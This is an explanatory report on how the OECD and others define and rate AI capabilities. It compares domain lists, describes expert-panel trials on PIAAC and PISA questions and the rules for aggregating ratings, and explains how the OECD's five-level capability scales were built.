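The table sets the OECD's domains beside three other lists. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted theirs from CHC theory with the help of Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who put that theory together. Google DeepMind's list, from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Unlike the other lists, the ADeLe list is meant for raters to describe what a question demands. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the list's designers formed its core by dividing seven broad capabilities from a 2021 paper by Tolan and colleagues into 11 dimensions. They then added five kinds of knowledge and two other features that make a question harder. The rows are approximate because few of the categories match exactly.

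| Area | OECD (9) | CHC-based battery (10) | Google DeepMind (10) | ADeLe (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and other output | Language | Reading and writing | Generation (text, speech and actions) | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | General knowledge; working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | Learning; memory | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; knowledge of everyday life, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences and social sciences |
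| Reasoning | Problem solving | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Attention and self-monitoring | Metacognition and critical thinking | – | Attention; metacognition; executive functions | Attention and scan; identifying relevant information; critical thinking processes; calibrating knowns and unknowns |
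| Social life | Social interaction | – | Social cognition | Mind modelling and social cognition |
| Creativity | Creativity | – | – | – |
| Perception | Vision | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception | – |
| Bodily action | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | – | – | – |
| Speed | – | Speed | – | – |
| Features of the question | – | – | – | Atypicality (how unusual it is); volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

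Some abilities that seem to be missing from a list are at least partly covered under another heading. Hendrycks and colleagues have no social domain, but they test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. DeepMind's list puts bodily action under "generation", so moving an arm belongs to the same faculty as writing a sentence. The OECD has no domain for hearing, but its language scale covers speech. ADeLe, however, has nothing on perception or movement, because its designers chose capabilities that apply to language models.

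Only Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a domain of its own. Kyllonen had advised against using human speed tests for AI. These are typically easy versions of other tests, such as simple vocabulary questions with a timer. Psychologists learn something about people from the differences in timing, but Kyllonen expected those differences to add little to what other tests show about a machine.

Only the OECD treats creativity as a separate domain. CHC theory places the production of ideas under long-term memory, because it is usually tested by having people think of many things quickly, such as words that begin with S and end with N. Kyllonen reports the criticism that this combines two quite different functions, since recalling a known fact is not creative. Hendrycks and colleagues also combine the two in their retrieval domain, which covers both producing ideas fluently and avoiding hallucinations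 (false statements that a model presents as fact), although a system could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

Domains also overlap within a single list. The OECD's social interaction scale includes aspects of language, problem solving and physical embodiment, and its language scale covers how well a system reasons and learns. Robotic intelligence involves co-ordinating nearly all the other domains. A system that reasons badly may therefore get low ratings in several domains, and a reader who counts those ratings will count one weakness several times. The OECD names overlapping capabilities as a problem for future versions. Human testing has long had the same problem. Pupils' PISA scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at between 0.8 and 0.9, but schools have good reasons to report them separately.

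### The case of memory

The choice of abilities affects how memory is measured. Carroll had one broad ability for memory and learning, and another for retrieving ideas and words. CHC theory instead separates short-term memory from long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate storage from retrieval, so three of their ten domains cover memory. Their storage domain covers whether a system can learn something new and keep it, for example by remembering a user's preferences and applying them later without a reminder. Their retrieval domain covers how well the system can access what it has already stored.

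That division would be a subtle one for people, who normally learn throughout their lives, but it is useful for AI because a language model can acquire an enormous number of facts in training and then retain nothing from a conversation it had yesterday. The OECD puts knowledge, learning and memory in a single domain because it considers them closely related. Its one rating therefore has to cover both what a model knows and its failure to learn more, and only the written description of each level can explain the difference.

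DeepMind treats learning and memory as separate abilities, whereas ADeLe has a dimension for learning but none for memory. Kyllonen also saw a case for leaving memory out. Memory tests often ask people to memorise arbitrary strings of words or symbols, which technology has made less necessary, and working memory correlates so highly with fluid intelligence that a separate measure may add little. That correlation was found in people, so it is a weak argument for leaving memory out of tests of AI. Under Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule, memory should be measured separately, because it is easy to imagine a machine that remembers everything and reasons poorly, as most databases do.

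### What makes a good list

Kyllonen wanted a comprehensive but short list of clearly defined abilities, with little overlap and a strong scientific basis. The OECD also wanted its indicators to be comprehensive, as well as understandable and relevant to policy. These aims suggest that a list should cover what matters, keep its items distinct, be testable in machines, and make sense to people outside the field, though no list can fully meet all four criteria.

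The most obvious conflict is between covering human abilities fully and keeping the results easy to understand. CHC theory has about 80 narrow abilities. Specialists working on the OECD's vision scale identified 32 component capabilities in vision alone, such as detecting objects and analysing motion. Few ministers would read a report that went into this much detail. Nine headings are manageable, but each then has to cover several components, and AI may be good at some and bad at others.

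Intelligibility also conflicts with separability. "Memory" and "creativity" are familiar words, but each covers several things that can vary independently, and the OECD notes that there are a hundred or more definitions of human creativity. ADeLe's "calibrating knowns and unknowns" is far more precise, but most readers will need to be told that it means recognising what one knows, what one does not know and what one is unsure of. This matters little for ADeLe, because the people who apply its scales work from detailed written rubrics.

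Abilities that are separate in principle can be hard to test separately. If a mathematics question includes a diagram, a model that gets it wrong may have misread the diagram or made a mistake in the mathematics. Psychologists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something the test was not supposed to measure, such as diagram reading in a mathematics test. Metacognition is especially hard to isolate, because a system has to be reasoning about something before anyone can see how well it monitors its reasoning. The OECD acknowledges that existing tests often do not separate the difficulty of a task from the amount of metacognition it requires.

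The hardest choice is what to do about abilities that matter but have no good tests. ADeLe was built from existing benchmarks, which kept it close to what researchers could already measure. Google DeepMind included several such abilities in its list, and in March 2026 it announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where it thought the shortage was worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The OECD included social interaction and creativity although benchmarks for them are scarce, so it has to rely on expert judgement for parts of these scales. Leaving these abilities out would have made the indicators easier to defend but much less useful to anyone thinking about teaching or care work.

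## Asking experts whether AI could pass tests made for people

Before the OECD settled on nine domains, it tried to compare AI with people more directly by asking computer scientists which questions AI could answer on tests that people had already taken. The AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which later built the indicators, grew out of a 2016 pilot study of this kind and kept revising the method until 2022.

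A test question gives raters far more detail than a one-line description of a task, and a new panel can rate the same question again five years later. The OECD team could also compare the experts' ratings of AI with the results of adults at every skill level, because about 250,000 adults took the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) between 2011 and 2018.

The table lists the trials, which the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes in detail. For PIAAC, the result is the share of questions that most of the experts thought AI could answer.

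| Trial | Panel | Test | Possible answers | Rule for combining them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC, May 2016 | 11 experts | Literacy, numeracy and problem solving | Yes, Maybe, No | Majority | 55% of literacy questions, about 80% of numeracy questions |
| PIAAC, December 2021 | 11 experts | 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, Don't know | Majority | 80% of literacy questions |
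| PIAAC, September 2022 | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning | The same numeracy questions | As in 2021 | Majority, pooled with the 2021 panel | About two-thirds of numeracy questions |
| PISA, 2022 | 12 core experts | 20 science questions | As in 2021 | Average | Confidence of 78% on easy questions, 56% on hard ones |
| PISA, 2022 | 33 new experts | The same science questions | Any figure from 0% to 100% | Average | Confidence of 73% on easy questions, 45% on hard ones |
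| Occupational tests, July 2022 | 12 experts | 13 practical tasks | A confidence rating from 0% | Average | Considerable variation between experts |

### The 2016 pilot

Eleven computer scientists received the PIAAC questions in advance and met for two days in May 2016. They had to say whether AI could answer each question. Nobody had built a system for taking PIAAC, so they had to imagine adapting existing techniques, for instance by training a program on similar questions. The group agreed that this imaginary project could take up to a year and cost up to $1 million.

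The OECD's *Computers and the future of skill demand* reported results that put computers close to the level of most working adults in all three skills. But the discussion had shown that some experts answered "Maybe" when they had no idea, while others used it to mean a hesitant Yes.

In one numeracy question, people had to count packaged bottles in a picture. Adults find this easy, and computers can count, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, this is a general weakness of tests made for people, because their designers take for granted abilities that nearly everyone has.

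The choice of panellists also affected the results. The full panel of eleven concluded that AI could already answer about 75% of the hardest numeracy questions, but the three members who forecast its performance in 2026 expected it to answer 40%. Those three happened to be the panel's greatest sceptics about numeracy.

### Surveys, discussions and the Delphi method

The team then turned to research on expert elicitation, the study of how to collect and combine experts' judgements. In their review of this research for the OECD, Baret, Révai and colleagues describe methods that differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another.

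The independent survey is at one extreme. Each expert answers alone, and the organisers average the answers. Random errors partly cancel out, nobody can dominate, and the method works with large panels. But an expert who knows of a relevant new system cannot tell the others about it, and someone who has misunderstood a question will not find out.

Structured group discussion is at the other extreme, with a facilitator leading a small group towards a common view. The 2016 pilot was close to this. Discussion suits complicated questions and people from different fields, who may need time to agree on what a question means. But it can also make a group overconfident, or push people towards a view that few of them would have reached alone.

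In the Delphi method, experts answer a survey anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, repeating this until they agree. Anonymity makes it easier to hold an unpopular view, while the feedback lets people learn from one another. A variant called the Policy Delphi is used to map disagreements instead. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used it with 29 specialists on European AI policy, where there may be no single correct answer. Baret and colleagues wanted consensus because what current AI can do is a matter of fact that experts should be able to establish.

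No method removes the risk of anchoring, which is people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see or give. In a meeting, the anchor may be the opinion of whoever speaks first. In a Delphi study, it may be the group average or an expert's own answer from the first round.

Organisers can also give some experts more weight than others. One approach is to first ask "seed" questions with known answers, then give more weight to the experts who did well on them. Baret and colleagues note that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the procedure may alienate the experts by testing them.

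### The 2021 follow-up

For the second PIAAC study, the OECD chose a modified Delphi method. Six of the eleven panellists had taken part in the pilot, and the original group had recommended most of the new ones. The panellists had two weeks to rate 113 questions online and could e-mail one another while they did so. For each question, they rated their confidence that AI could carry out the task as 0% (a firm No), 25% (a probable No), 50% (Maybe), 75% (a probable Yes) or 100% (a firm Yes). The limits of one year and $1 million still applied.

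Ten days later the experts met online for four hours. Each had a sheet showing their own ratings beside the group average, and they mainly discussed the questions they had disagreed on. They could then change their ratings, but none did. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts had already explained at the meeting how their views had changed, and were reluctant to go through so many questions again. The study therefore lacked the second round of ratings that defines the Delphi method, and the published figures come from the survey conducted before the discussion.

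The results for literacy were fairly clear. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that experts judged AI able to answer 80% of the questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. PIAAC sorts questions by difficulty from below Level 1 to Level 5, and places people at the level where they answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly. On Level 3 questions, the experts' estimate for AI rose from 48% to around 70%, while an average adult gets 43% right. This rise was plausible because developers had introduced large language models between the two assessments.

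Overall, the experts' ratings put AI roughly on a par with adults at Level 3. Because 90% of adults in the participating OECD countries are at or below that level, the OECD wrote that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. That figure is generous because it includes the 35% of adults at Level 3, whom AI was expected only to match. The share below Level 3 is 54%.

The numeracy result was a range because AI's pattern of success differed from a person's. The experts thought AI could answer 67% of the easiest questions, 75% of those at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% of the hardest. An adult at Level 2 gets 89% of the easiest questions right. AI therefore looked like a Level 2 adult on the easier questions and a Level 3 adult on the harder ones. Since 57% of adults are at or below Level 2 and 88% at or below Level 3, the OECD reported that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults.

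The numeracy figure was 14 points lower than in 2016. AI had surely not got worse at arithmetic in five years, so the measurement was flawed.

### How ten ratings can give different verdicts

Part of the difficulty was how to turn a set of ratings into a verdict. Suppose ten experts rate one question. Four are certain that AI cannot answer it and say 0%. One says 50%. The other five think it probably can and say 75%. The OECD tried several rules for combining such ratings, and here they disagree:

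| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, ignoring Maybe | 5 Yes, 4 No | AI can answer the question |
| Two-thirds majority, ignoring Maybe | 5 out of 9 is 56% | No verdict, so the question drops out |
| Majority weighted by confidence, ignoring Maybe | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 for Yes; 4 × 1 = 4 for No | Neither side reaches half of the nine votes, so the question drops out |
| Average | (5 × 75 + 1 × 50 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 42.5% | The experts lean slightly towards No |

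If the experts gave these ratings to every question in a test, AI would score 100% by simple majority and 42.5% by averaging. A simple majority counts five hesitant answers as a definite success. Averaging reflects their hesitation, but the result measures the experts' confidence rather than the number of questions AI would get right.

The OECD used the simple majority for its main PIAAC results because it gives a share of questions, which looks like a human test score. But a score of 67% for AI means that on 67% of the questions, more experts thought AI could answer correctly than thought it couldn't. For an adult, the same score is an estimated chance of success based on actual answers.

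In literacy, the experts reached a two-thirds majority on 48 of the 57 questions, and requiring that rather than a simple majority changed AI's score substantially only at the highest difficulty levels. There the score rose from 70% to 86%, because three disputed questions dropped out and left only seven. In numeracy, the experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions, and just one of those was among the hardest. Many of the simple majorities depended on a single vote.

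### Why the experts disagreed about numeracy

Of the 15 experts who rated the numeracy test in 2021 and 2022, five gave AI an average rating of 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more. The experts expressed little uncertainty, as only 12% of the numeracy ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20% of the literacy ratings.

For example, Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis, gave an average rating for numeracy of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. Rus explained that the second time he had imagined a much more general system, one that could handle mathematical problems as flexibly as a person. The drop therefore mostly reflected a change in how he understood the task, rather than in his opinion of the technology.

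The instructions specified one system per test, but experts disagreed about what counted as one system. For example, one numeracy question involved calculating a salesperson's travel expenses for the last trip in a logbook, by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts gave the question a high rating because they thought developers could train an existing system to do this with enough similar tables. Others agreed but gave it a low rating, because the same system would also have to handle all the other questions, including those with maps, graphs and pictures.

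One of the optimists proposed a collection of specialised programs, each trained on one type of question, with another program to send each question to the right one. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program had worked similarly. This design could satisfy a literal reading of the instructions, but the experts agreed that small changes to the questions would make it fail. An expert who gave middling ratings preferred to combine more general components, such as ones for language, image processing and reasoning by analogy. Some of those who gave low ratings were thinking of a single model trained on text, images and other data together. Such models were still at an early stage in 2021.

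The experts also disagreed about how much adaptation to allow. Many considered a budget of $1 million unrealistically small for a commercial AI project. The more optimistic experts thought that more than $10 million would be enough to master the literacy test. The pessimists replied that a general system would need a scientific breakthrough, so money was not the obstacle. Even trivial features of the test caused trouble. For example, some questions required clicking on the answer, which could be hard for a computer even if it had worked out the answer correctly.

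The third source of disagreement was how general the system had to be. A program might need to answer only the PIAAC questions, or any similar question an adult could be expected to answer. In literacy, for instance, a program can sometimes find the right passage by matching its words to those in the question. Some experts accepted this "shallow" processing. Others argued that a system would have to interpret the text's meaning to answer similar questions outside the test, and gave lower ratings.

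These problems affected both tests but were worse for numeracy. Its questions came in more formats and were further from what AI researchers usually worked on. The literacy questions resembled existing commercial applications and an established benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset.

The panel's membership also changed between the two years, which made the numeracy results harder to compare. The six experts who took part in both years would, as a group, have reported an *increase* in numeracy, from 54% to 93% of Level 3 questions. That figure is uncertain too, because it comes from six people and one of them, Rus, had moved sharply in the other direction. In literacy, the same six experts' estimates rose from 48% to 85% of all questions, which agrees with the full panels and makes the improvement easier to believe.

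The experts' views of the technology differed much less than their ratings. In discussion, they generally agreed that developers could build systems for narrow sets of questions if they had enough examples, and that no current system could do everything the tests required. Their ratings differed largely because they interpreted what they were being asked to rate in different ways.

### New instructions

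If the problem was how the task was defined, clearer instructions should help. The team wrote a document explaining which skills the test measures and what makes a question hard, with nine sample questions of varying difficulty. Supplying many more sample questions would have been the simplest way to show experts the full range a system had to handle, but PIAAC has a limited stock.

It also asked each expert to describe a single system that could tackle the whole test and rate how well that system would do on each question. Experts were to imagine a project the size of a major commercial development, instead of one limited to $1 million. They could assume that someone had converted the questions into a convenient format, as long as this did not change the ability the test was meant to measure.

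In September 2022, four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy test under these rules. They found the instructions clear and had no trouble with the idea of a single system, but their ratings still ranged from mostly negative to mostly positive. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings fell from 35 points in the first round to 24, but in literacy it was only about 15 to 17.

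This time the experts disagreed about timing. The field was moving so fast that a year of hypothetical development made a large difference. Three of the four thought that a project started then would succeed within the year. The fourth gave low ratings to AI as it stood, but agreed that it would probably reach that point within a year. The OECD concluded that future instructions should allow less time.

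### Whether more experts would help

A panel of 11 is so small that one unusual member can change the result. To see whether a larger panel would be more reliable, the team chose 20 published science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. First, 12 of its regular experts rated the questions and met to discuss their ratings, as before. The team then looked for new experts to complete the survey alone, without seeing the questions in advance.

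Recruiting experts was hard. The team contacted 189 people, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Fifteen of the 33 were graduate students, whom the team offered €250 each. The team randomly assigned each experienced researcher an offer of €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. More than half of those offered only the money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The experts most often mentioned interest in the assessment as their reason for taking part.

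The two panels gave similar results. Average confidence on questions of medium difficulty was 62% among the regular experts and 53% among the new ones, and the larger panel was somewhat less confident at every level. Since the extra experts had required a lot of money and effort, the OECD decided to keep working with small groups it knew well.

The comparison supports that decision less strongly than it seems to. The regular experts had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced researchers who completed the survey (a recruitment method called snowballing). People tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect, so the two panels may have had the same blind spots. Averaging over more people reduces random error but not errors they all share.

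### Occupational tests

PIAAC and PISA measure general skills. To find out how AI would do at the practical work of particular occupations, the OECD team also used examinations that people must pass to qualify. According to Staneva, a member of the team, the tasks came from final examinations in German vocational training and from American licensing and certification tests. In one task, a product designer designs a new lid for a container, and in another, a cosmetologist gives a manicure.

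Kalamova reports that 12 experts in the trial rated 13 such tasks in July 2022. They had a week to complete the survey and met online a week later for three hours. The instructions no longer included a budget or a deadline. Experts could assume any amount of development, as long as it used established AI techniques.

A manicure requires vision, delicate movement and some conversation, so few experts know about every technology involved. A specialist in language models may know little about what the best robot hands can do. Baret and colleagues suspect that experts rate AI too low on parts of a task outside their own field because they have not heard of the latest advances. The ratings varied considerably, as they did in the other trials. The team then asked experts to rate AI on parts of the tasks, and later on scales for the separate capabilities involved.

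### Comparing the ratings with actual results

Expert ratings are most useful where nobody can test AI directly, but the only way to know whether to trust them is to compare them with direct tests. In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to give PISA questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The experts had already rated sixteen of the science questions.

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. The experts' average confidence was above 50% for 11 of those 12 and 47% for the other. Of the four questions the model got wrong, the experts were doubtful about two and rated the other two at 55% and 62%. If anything above 50% counts as a Yes, they were right about 13 of the 16 questions.

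The OECD took this as evidence that experts can correctly judge the state of the art. It is weak evidence, because someone who answered Yes to every question would have got 12 right. The experts were also rating a system that developers could adapt to the test, while GPT-3.5 was a general model. A stronger check would need more questions that the model failed.

The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* also compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 15-year-old students. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science, but worse in mathematics. GPT-3.5 answered 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* gives a lower figure of 28% for March 2022.

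These results fit the literacy ratings better than the numeracy ratings. GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the PISA reading questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, close to the 80% the experts had expected on PIAAC. In mathematics, the model fell well short of the two-thirds implied by the panel's majority votes. The comparison is loose because PISA and PIAAC contain different questions and nobody had spent a year adapting GPT-3.5. Still, the results seem to give some support to the experts who doubted that a general system could yet handle such questions.

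In 2021 the experts also rated every PIAAC question for 2026, and a majority predicted that AI would be able to answer each literacy and numeracy question. The four specialists consulted in 2022 expected the same for numeracy. Under a majority rule, a forecast of 100% means that most experts said Yes to each question, not that they expected a perfect score.

The GPT results date from three years before that deadline, and AI has since become far better at mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored highly on AIME, a competition whose problems are much harder than working out a salesperson's expenses. The panel was right to expect rapid progress. The three sceptics of 2016, who thought AI would answer only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions correctly in 2026, were too cautious.

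However, AIME is a poor guide to the rest of the prediction because it does not test whether a model can read a bar chart or count bottles in a photograph. A proper check would give one model all 113 PIAAC questions with their original images and score its answers the same way PIAAC scores adults' answers.

### From test questions to scales

By the end of 2022 the team had good reasons to stop asking experts to rate test questions. The work took a lot of the experts' time, and the OECD wanted to repeat it every two to five years. Baret and colleagues doubted it could do this with a large panel, and even a small one had been much more expensive than they had expected.

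When the experts explained their ratings, they kept referring to benchmark results they happened to know. No one could keep up with the thousands of benchmarks in use, so two experts might disagree only because they had read different papers. Collecting the results systematically made more sense than asking people to recall them, so the team began to examine benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations as direct measures of AI capabilities.

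Benchmark results could not fully replace judgement. Most cover narrow tasks, and researchers have little reason to build benchmarks for tasks that are commercially unimportant or far beyond current AI. Someone also has to decide which results are sound and what they imply about a broad capability such as language.

In the trials, experts had repeatedly failed to agree on a percentage, but after discussion they could usually agree on a description of what AI did well and where it still failed. A scale whose levels consist of such descriptions makes use of that agreement. It can also define how general and reliable a system must be at each level, which the PIAAC raters had to decide for themselves. The OECD therefore asked groups of specialists to write scales of this kind.

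## Building the OECD's five-level scales with experts

The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, divided into teams that each covered one domain. Each team first identified the dimensions that make its domain hard for a machine, such as the amount of clutter around an object that a robot has to pick up. It then wrote descriptors for five levels, from problems AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The team linked these descriptors to the evidence it could find, including benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems. Where no suitable test existed, the experts used their judgement. Outside reviewers commented in late 2024, and the OECD revised the text before releasing the beta version.

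The OECD also counts 32 experts who wrote the chapters of the accompanying technical report. The nine published scales list 32 authors too, but the teams varied in size. Fourteen people wrote the scale for social interaction, while the cognitive scientist Christian Lebiere worked alone on the one for knowledge, learning and memory, as Messina did on manipulation. Outside review mattered most in those two domains, because a sole author has no colleague to question where one level ends and the next begins.

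### The language scale, level by level

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the language scale, one of nine the OECD published together. They chose six dimensions. Three concern language itself: how well a system handles meaning, grammar and style; whether it can understand and produce both speech and text; and how many languages it covers. The other three are its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn. Each level describes a system on all six dimensions.

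At level 1, a system matches keywords in text in a single language. It has no knowledge of the world and changes only when a person rewrites its rules. The typical task is a keyword search of the web.

A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences and solves simple problems, using knowledge from one corpus, or collection of texts. It handles two modalities, such as text and speech, but only in the languages with the most data. Its developers may have to change its design and retrain it to improve it. The typical task is syntactic parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The team gave Apple's assistant Siri as an example and placed it low in this level because its knowledge and reasoning were weak.

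Level 3 requires a system to get meanings right reliably, draw on knowledge from several corpora, and do some logical and social reasoning. The system handles most modalities and a variety of languages, even where it has only modest training data. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories. In November 2024 the team placed the best language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, roughly at this level.

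At level 4, a system interprets context appropriately and uses knowledge from across the web to analyse complex subjects. It works in all modalities and in many languages, including some with little written material. It also learns continuously, so developers can release major new versions without redesigning it. The typical task is dialogue.

A level 5 system uses style, tone and humour well. It combines up-to-date knowledge of the world with critical thinking, can learn any language immediately from a small amount of data, and keeps learning for as long as it is in use. Typical tasks are describing what happens in a video and reasoning step by step about real situations.

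The evidence comes from the thousands of tests that researchers have written for language systems. The field divides these tests into about 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering. The team sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. AI's current performance on a type of task often corresponded roughly to one of the levels, and the typical tasks in the descriptors reflect this.

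A system's level depends on how well it does these tasks and in what conditions, so the tasks can mislead a reader who treats them as a checklist. ChatGPT is best known for dialogue, a level 4 task, but the team put it at level 3. A scripted customer-service program also holds dialogues in a limited way.

### How the evidence differs between scales

Language has more tests than any other domain except perhaps vision. Several teams had far less to work with, as the OECD's account of their evidence makes clear:

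| Scale | Authors | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Major benchmarks for about 20 types of task |
| Social interaction | 14 | Analysis of several well-known systems on seven dimensions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, human tests that researchers could adapt, and example systems |
| Creativity | 2 | Examples of systems; the few existing benchmarks cover only the lower levels |
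| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with an estimate of how much metacognition each question demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 1 | Analysis of what the design of each type of system allows it to store, retrieve and learn |
| Vision | 3 | 120 computer vision applications, and judgements on 32 component capabilities |
| Manipulation | 1 | 11 benchmark tasks, mostly relevant to the lower levels |
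| Robotic intelligence | 4 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The vision team came closest to a systematic survey. It sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that performed fairly robustly, and placed each one on the scale. Half were at level 2, and only three reached level 4. The team also collected judgements about the 32 component capabilities from published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o. Both exercises suggested that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance. ChatGPT's answers add little, since its knowledge of computer vision comes largely from what researchers have written.

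Lebiere's evidence concerns how systems work instead of how well they score, and it can rule out some ratings. For example, a level 4 system has to learn incrementally from its interactions with the world, so a model that stops learning when its training ends cannot qualify, however many questions it answers correctly. But a design that permits learning does not guarantee that the system learns well. Lebiere therefore proposed measurements that researchers could develop, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learnt.

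In most domains, there is less evidence for the higher levels. The OECD explains that the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, while the higher ones include things that nobody has evaluated, for which the experts supplied estimates. Messina found no benchmark that fully covered level 4 or 5 in manipulation, where typical tasks include unloading a dishwasher and helping a person dress.

### Levels ordered by difficulty for AI

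The levels are ordered by what has been hard for AI, which often differs from what people find hard. On the OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory, financial accounting is a level 1 task and household chores are at level 4, even though people train for years to become accountants and most teenagers can tidy a kitchen. Similarly, small children learn a language from far less text and speech than an AI system needs, an ability the language scale places at level 5. A level 2 rating therefore does not mean that a machine resembles a young child or will develop like one.

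Ordering by difficulty also implies that a system at one level can do everything below it. Psychologists call this a Guttman scale, and they check for it by counting how often people pass a hard item but fail an easier one. AI systems can break this pattern. Forbus and Kyllonen, who wrote the problem-solving scale, observed that language models could attempt problems written in everyday language, which is a level 3 capability. But the kinds of problem the models could handle were closer to level 1, where someone has already put the problem into a precise form such as an equation.

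The way the teams built the scales partly determined the results. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the lower levels describe steps AI has already taken and the upper levels describe steps it has yet to take. Current systems are therefore bound to fall somewhere in the middle, and the experts put AI at level 2 or 3 in all nine domains. The OECD calls this "an indirect consequence" of its approach. If the same teams had written the scales in 2015, they would probably have put the AI of 2015 at about the same levels.

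The steps between levels have no fixed size, so level 3 out of 5 does not mean that a system has covered 60% of the distance to human ability. Different people set the levels in each domain, so a 3 in language and a 2 in manipulation do not show how far ahead language is. This matters in practice because the OECD now uses the indicators to calculate how far AI is from what each occupation requires.

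Change over time is more informative. If raters use the same descriptors two years later and move AI from level 3 to level 4, AI has gained capabilities. The comparison works only if the descriptors stay the same. The language team warned that a task may move to another level when researchers make its benchmark harder, and the OECD also intends to refine the scales. Test organisations handle this problem by repeating some questions in each edition, as PISA does. The OECD could similarly rate new systems on both the old and the new descriptors for at least one round.

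Unlike the other scales, the one Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen wrote for metacognition and critical thinking describes how much metacognition a task demands, without referring to AI or to people. Their example for level 1 is a robot that has to cook vichyssoise, a cold soup, for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take. For level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to someone called Jason.

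The soup is surely harder for a robot, as most readers would expect, and the robotic intelligence scale places a cooking robot that chooses from the ingredients available at level 4. The metacognition scale, however, counts only the self-monitoring a task involves, such as realising that the recipe needs a substitute for cream. The e-mail request is vaguer, and the assistant has to decide how similar a file name must be, when to conclude that it cannot find the file, and whether it has access to the e-mail system. This is a reasonable account of metacognition, but the two examples make the scale harder for a minister to use. Sending the file would not be enough to put an AI agent at level 5, because the descriptor also covers long-term goals and decisions about when to delegate or give up.

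### "Most aspects" or "all aspects"

Each level combines several dimensions, so the OECD needs a rule for systems that meet only some of the requirements, and it gives two versions. In its overview chapter, the OECD says a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described at a level. But in its chapter on method, it says that AI ranked at a level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level.

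A system's rating can depend on whether it must show most aspects of a level or all of them. For example, a system that reaches level 3 on four of the six language dimensions and level 2 on the other two would earn a 3 under the first rule and a 2 under the second. The OECD's experts placed real language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because the models reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not learn dynamically. The models received a 3 because they had most of the other aspects of that level. They would have received a 2 if all aspects had been required.

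One of those weaknesses, the lack of continuous learning, should not have counted against language models, because continuous learning first appears at level 4. The published descriptor for level 3 requires only that developers can improve a system by fine-tuning and similar methods, which they could already do with language models in 2024. The experts may have had an earlier draft in mind, or understood level 3 more broadly than its descriptor suggests.

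The two versions of the rule are easier to reconcile if "all aspects" refers to what AI systems can do collectively. The OECD adds that a specific system may lack some aspects of a capability, because the scales reflect the general state of the art. For example, it places both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. It describes ChatGPT 4o as having a strong social memory but no body, and AIBO as having a body and basic social perception but being worse at solving social problems. No single product combines their strengths, so a care home that buys a level 2 system may not get everything in the descriptor.

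That reading does not settle how to rate a system whose dimensions differ. *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 overall in problem solving, although they reach level 3 in their ability to work from everyday language. The weaker dimension decided that rating, whereas in language the models received the higher level despite their weaknesses. The difference may be justified, since solving a problem is surely more important than understanding how it is phrased. But then some dimensions count for more than others, and the word "most" gives raters no guidance on which. Publishing a level for each dimension beside the overall rating would let readers see where a system falls short.

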